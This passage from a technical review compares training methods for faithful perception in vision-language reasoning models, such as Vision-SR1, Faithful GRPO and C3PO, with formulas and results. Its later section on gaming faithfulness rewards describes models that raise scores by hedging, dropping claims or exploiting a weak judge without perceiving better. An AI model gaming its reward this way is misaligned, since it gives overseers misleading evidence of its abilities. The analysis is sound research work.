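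Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, test whether a model's description of an image contains enough information to answer the question. In the first pass, the model sees the image and writes a description $c$, a reasoning chain and an answer. In the second, the same model gets only the question $q$ and the description, and answers again. The visual reward is 1 if this second answer $\hat{a}$ matches the correct answer $a^*$:

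$$\hat{a} = f_\theta(c,q), \qquad r_{\text{visual}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \hat{a} = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both passes also earn a small reward for following the format. In the car example, the visual reward helps C, because its description is accurate and the second pass could add correctly from it. The visual reward does not help with B, because B describes one real car and calls a bus a car, which also leads to the answer "two".

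Li, Yu and colleagues call a description faithful if it yields the right answer, but a description can do that without being true to the image. It could state the answer outright, and if the model can guess the answer from the question, any description would count as faithful. Subtracting the model's accuracy without descriptions from its accuracy with them would show how much the descriptions contribute.

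It is also unclear how the visual reward affects the description. The method computes a separate advantage for each pass. According to the published definitions, the visual advantage applies to the tokens generated in the second pass, but the model writes the description in the first. The visual reward would then train the model more to reason from descriptions than to write accurate ones, though the code may differ from the equations.

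The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL and MiMo-VL as base models and report fewer hallucinations and less reliance on language shortcuts. In the outside test described earlier, from *Faithful-MR1*, Vision-SR1-7B stated more of the required visual facts than Vision-R1-7B but used fewer of them correctly. The two models had different training data, so the method may not explain either difference.

### Faithfulness as a constraint

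When faithfulness is one term in a summed reward, a model can trade some of it for more correct answers. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, instead set minimum levels for faithfulness. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example reasoning chains and then with ordinary GRPO. The resulting model averaged 65.2% accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks, 1 point above the base model, but its chain contradicted its answer in 26.1% of responses. In one case, the chain argued for "lamp" but the model answered "box", which was correct. On average, a judge model accepted 72.7% of the visual claims.

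Their method, Faithful GRPO, uses three scores:

- Consistency, $R_C$, is 1 if a text-only judge finds that the answer follows from the chain.
- Semantic grounding, $R_S$, is the share of sentences with a visual claim that a vision-language judge accepts.
- Spatial grounding, $R_G$, measures how well the boxes that the model draws around objects match annotated ones.

Training maximises the expected reward for the task, which combines the right answer and the right format, subject to a minimum average $\tau$ for each score:

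$$\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_C]\ge\tau_C,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_S]\ge\tau_S,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_G]\ge\tau_G$$

In practice, each score $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$ that changes during training. If $\bar{c}_k$ is the average score in the current batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the change, then

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k), \qquad \hat{A} = \hat{A}_{\text{task}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \hat{A}_k$$

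with $\lambda_k$ kept between 0 and a fixed maximum. For instance, with a threshold of 0.9, a batch average of 0.7 and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight rises by 0.02. It falls again once the average exceeds 0.9.

This can do what Perception-R1's fixed weights did not do in the example. Of the two responses with right answers, A has a semantic grounding score of 1 and B has 0.5. Normalising over these two gives grounding advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B. B's total from the task and grounding is therefore $1-\lambda_S$, which becomes negative once $\lambda_S$ exceeds 1. C gets no credit for its true statements, because $R_C$ and $R_S$ count only responses with right answers. Kancheti and colleagues restrict them this way so that the model can't meet the thresholds with accurate descriptions and wrong answers.

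The constraints are softer than the term suggests. They apply to averages, so individual chains can still be unfaithful, and their weights are capped, so training may never reach a threshold. The advantage is still a weighted sum, although its weights adapt. Normalising each score separately stops a score with a large spread from dominating the others. The researchers say it prevents a score from disappearing when it is the same for the whole group, but such a score still has an advantage of zero.

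The abstract reports that contradictions between the reasoning chain and the answer fell from 24.5% to 1.7%, though the main text gives the starting figure as 26.1%. Visual grounding improved by 13%, and accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO. Adding consistency and spatial grounding directly to the reward reduced contradictions but lowered accuracy, and multiplying the rewards made both worse. These comparisons support the method, but the measures of faithfulness are also the training rewards. A chain that agrees with its answer is not necessarily behaviourally faithful, because the model may have learned to write a better justification.

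### Rewards for single steps

Perception-R1 and Faithful GRPO give every step in a response the same advantage, whether the step is true or false. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual sentences instead, in a text-only setting where small models answer questions about a passage. If the final answer is right, each sentence in the chain gets +1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it does not. The method also cuts a chain at its first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue from the text before it, so training can compare a good and a bad continuation.

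On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method achieved an average accuracy score of 62.3, compared with 44.9 without training and 38.7 with GRPO. GRPO is a weak baseline here because it lowered the model's accuracy. The share of faithful answers was only slightly higher with the method (79.8%) than with GRPO (77.3%).

Nie and colleagues also tested whether false steps matter when the answer is right. They built new questions from such steps, and the same small model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. This figure overstates the typical risk, because they wrote five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. The approach would be harder to apply to images, since a checker would have to compare each sentence with a picture instead of a passage.

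### C3PO and deliberately induced hallucinations

C3PO, the method from Fang and colleagues, trains on pairs of better and worse reasoning chains instead of rewards. It has two stages and starts from 20,000 questions about images.

In the first stage, the model writes a reasoning chain and an answer for each question. The program LLMLingua-2 scores each token's importance and removes the lowest-scoring 10%, mostly function words and transitions. The model then trains on its own shortened chains with the original answers. Fang and colleagues expect that removing text that adds little will give visual details more influence.

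The second stage needs a preferred response and three rejected ones for each question:

- For the preferred response, Qwen3-VL-30B corrects the model's chain with as few changes as possible, using the image and a reference answer. LLMLingua-2 shortens the corrected chain, and the reference answer follows it.
- The first rejected response is the model's ordinary output.
- The second comes from a version of the image with 30% masked, which pushes the model towards its language priors.
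- The third comes from a misleading prompt, which tells the model to rely on its language prior and add plausible details that the image does not support.

For the bicycle photograph, the preferred chain might describe a black bicycle and two cars. The ordinary chain might describe the bicycle as yellow. The model might add a pedestrian when given the masked image, and produce a story about a courier on a delivery when given the misleading prompt.

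The model then learns to prefer the corrected chain $z^+$ to each rejected chain $z^-$ when it sees the original image $v$ and question $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RE}} = -\sum_{z^-}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^+\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^+\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(z^-\mid v,x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z^-\mid v,x)}\right)$$

$p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the corrected chain gains probability relative to the rejected ones. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$, does the same for the chain and answer together. A third, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Anc}}$, discourages the model from making the preferred response less likely than before, which can otherwise happen if the rejected ones lose more probability. Training minimises the sum of the three, with the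 second weighted between 0.5 and 2 depending on the model.

The table shows results for five models trained to reason. CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is the percentage of 300 captions that mention an object not in the image. AMBER contains more than 15,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

| Model | CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, original | Shortened chains only | Full C3PO | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
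| R1-Onevision-7B | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
| Orsta-R1-7B | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 | 82.9 → 84.6 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | 44.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 83.3 → 85.0 |
| MM-R1-7B | 37.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 84.4 → 85.6 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 41.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 82.3 → 84.0 |

The drop in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> ranges from 5 captions for R1-Onevision to 16 for Orsta-R1. AMBER gives stronger evidence because it has far more questions, and four of the five gains there are too large to be sampling error alone. R1-Onevision benefited least, and its accuracy on POPE's questions about common objects fell from 82.8% to 82.5%. Fang and colleagues also report longer and more detailed descriptions, so the models did not reduce hallucination by saying less.

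The induced hallucinations contribute only part of the gain. Without the masked images and misleading prompts, Orsta-R1's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> was 37.0 instead of 35.3, a difference of 5 captions. Without the loss on chain and answer together, the score was 39.7, the same as with shortened chains alone. Training this model to prefer better chains therefore did not help by itself, which is surprising because the method assumes that better chains produce better answers.

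Fang and colleagues also prove that both stages improve a theoretical balance between brevity and useful information, but the proof assumes that the removed tokens carry no further information about the right answer and that correction adds such information. Experiments would need to establish both assumptions.

### Which studies measured the chain

The table compares the main results. For the first four methods, the comparison is with answer-only training unless the entry names another model.

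| Method | Base model | Faithfulness measure | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chains without an essential perception error, judged by people | 48% → 60% | 50.6 → 53.0 |
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Perception errors among wrong answers, judged by people | 30.5% fewer | 47.9 → 49.9 |
| Vision-SR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Required visual facts stated, in the outside test | 74.6%, against 70.2% for Vision-R1 | Reported gain |
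| Faithful GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Visual claims accepted by a judge model | 13% higher | Reported gain over 65.2 |
| C3PO | Orsta-R1-7B, also the comparison | Captions with an invented object | 40.7% → 35.3% | 82.9 → 84.6 (AMBER) |

Only Perception-R1 and Faithful GRPO scored perception in reasoning chains with both right and wrong answers. Perception-R1 used human raters but covered only 50 problems, while Faithful GRPO used a judge model. Vision-SR1's reward treats a right answer as evidence of good perception, and C3PO's results are for captions and yes-or-no answers.

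Another reason higher accuracy is weak evidence of better perception is that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or incorrect, according to earlier work cited in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026). Most of the models in this section are also Qwen models. Training with a random perception reward would show how much of the gain depends on what the reward measures.

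### Gaming a faithfulness reward

A model can raise its faithfulness score without perceiving images more accurately, and the easiest way to do so depends on what the score counts. The semantic grounding score in Faithful GRPO is a form of precision, so deleting a false claim raises it, just as it raises $F_{\text{chain}}$. Hedging can also raise the score, because the procedure filters out hedging sentences before scoring. For example, a claim that the bicycle "might be yellow" may not count.

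Requiring a right answer discourages a model from saying too little, since it will then often answer wrongly. The spatial score checks for this more directly by dividing by the number of boxes the model drew or the number annotated, whichever is larger. If there are two cars, a model that boxes only one perfectly scores 0.5, and so does a model that boxes both perfectly and adds two false boxes.

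Perception-R1 has the opposite weakness because its reward is a form of recall. It counts how many listed facts the response states and does not penalize false claims that are not on the list. Xiao and colleagues found that the reward made responses more repetitive, so they added the repetition penalty.

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy on MathVerse fell to 46.1%, below the original model's 47.4%. With a vision-language judge that looked at the image directly, without a list of facts, the reward similarly levelled off after about 100 training steps, and answers were less accurate than with the list.

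As a control, they randomly reversed some of the judge's decisions. Average accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.9% with 10% reversed and to 51.5% with 20% reversed. They call the method robust because both figures exceed the 50.6% for GRPO. But training with the repetition penalty and no perception reward reached 51.7%, so at 20% noise the perception reward no longer helped. Random mistakes are also less dangerous than systematic ones, because a model can't learn to trigger them the way it can learn to write whatever a judge consistently accepts.

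PAPO uses no judge, but a model can still exploit its masking term. When that term was weighted too heavily, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy dropped to 34.4%. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model wrote unrelated words in the middle of its reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that larger models collapsed more easily, and that hiding the whole image made collapse more likely than hiding part of it. Their entropy terms prevented collapse at moderate weights but not at the highest weight they tried.

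C3PO's preferred chains depend on Qwen3-VL's corrections, which Fang and colleagues say are unsatisfactory for some examples. If Qwen3-VL also misread the bicycle as yellow, the training would teach the model to prefer the error.
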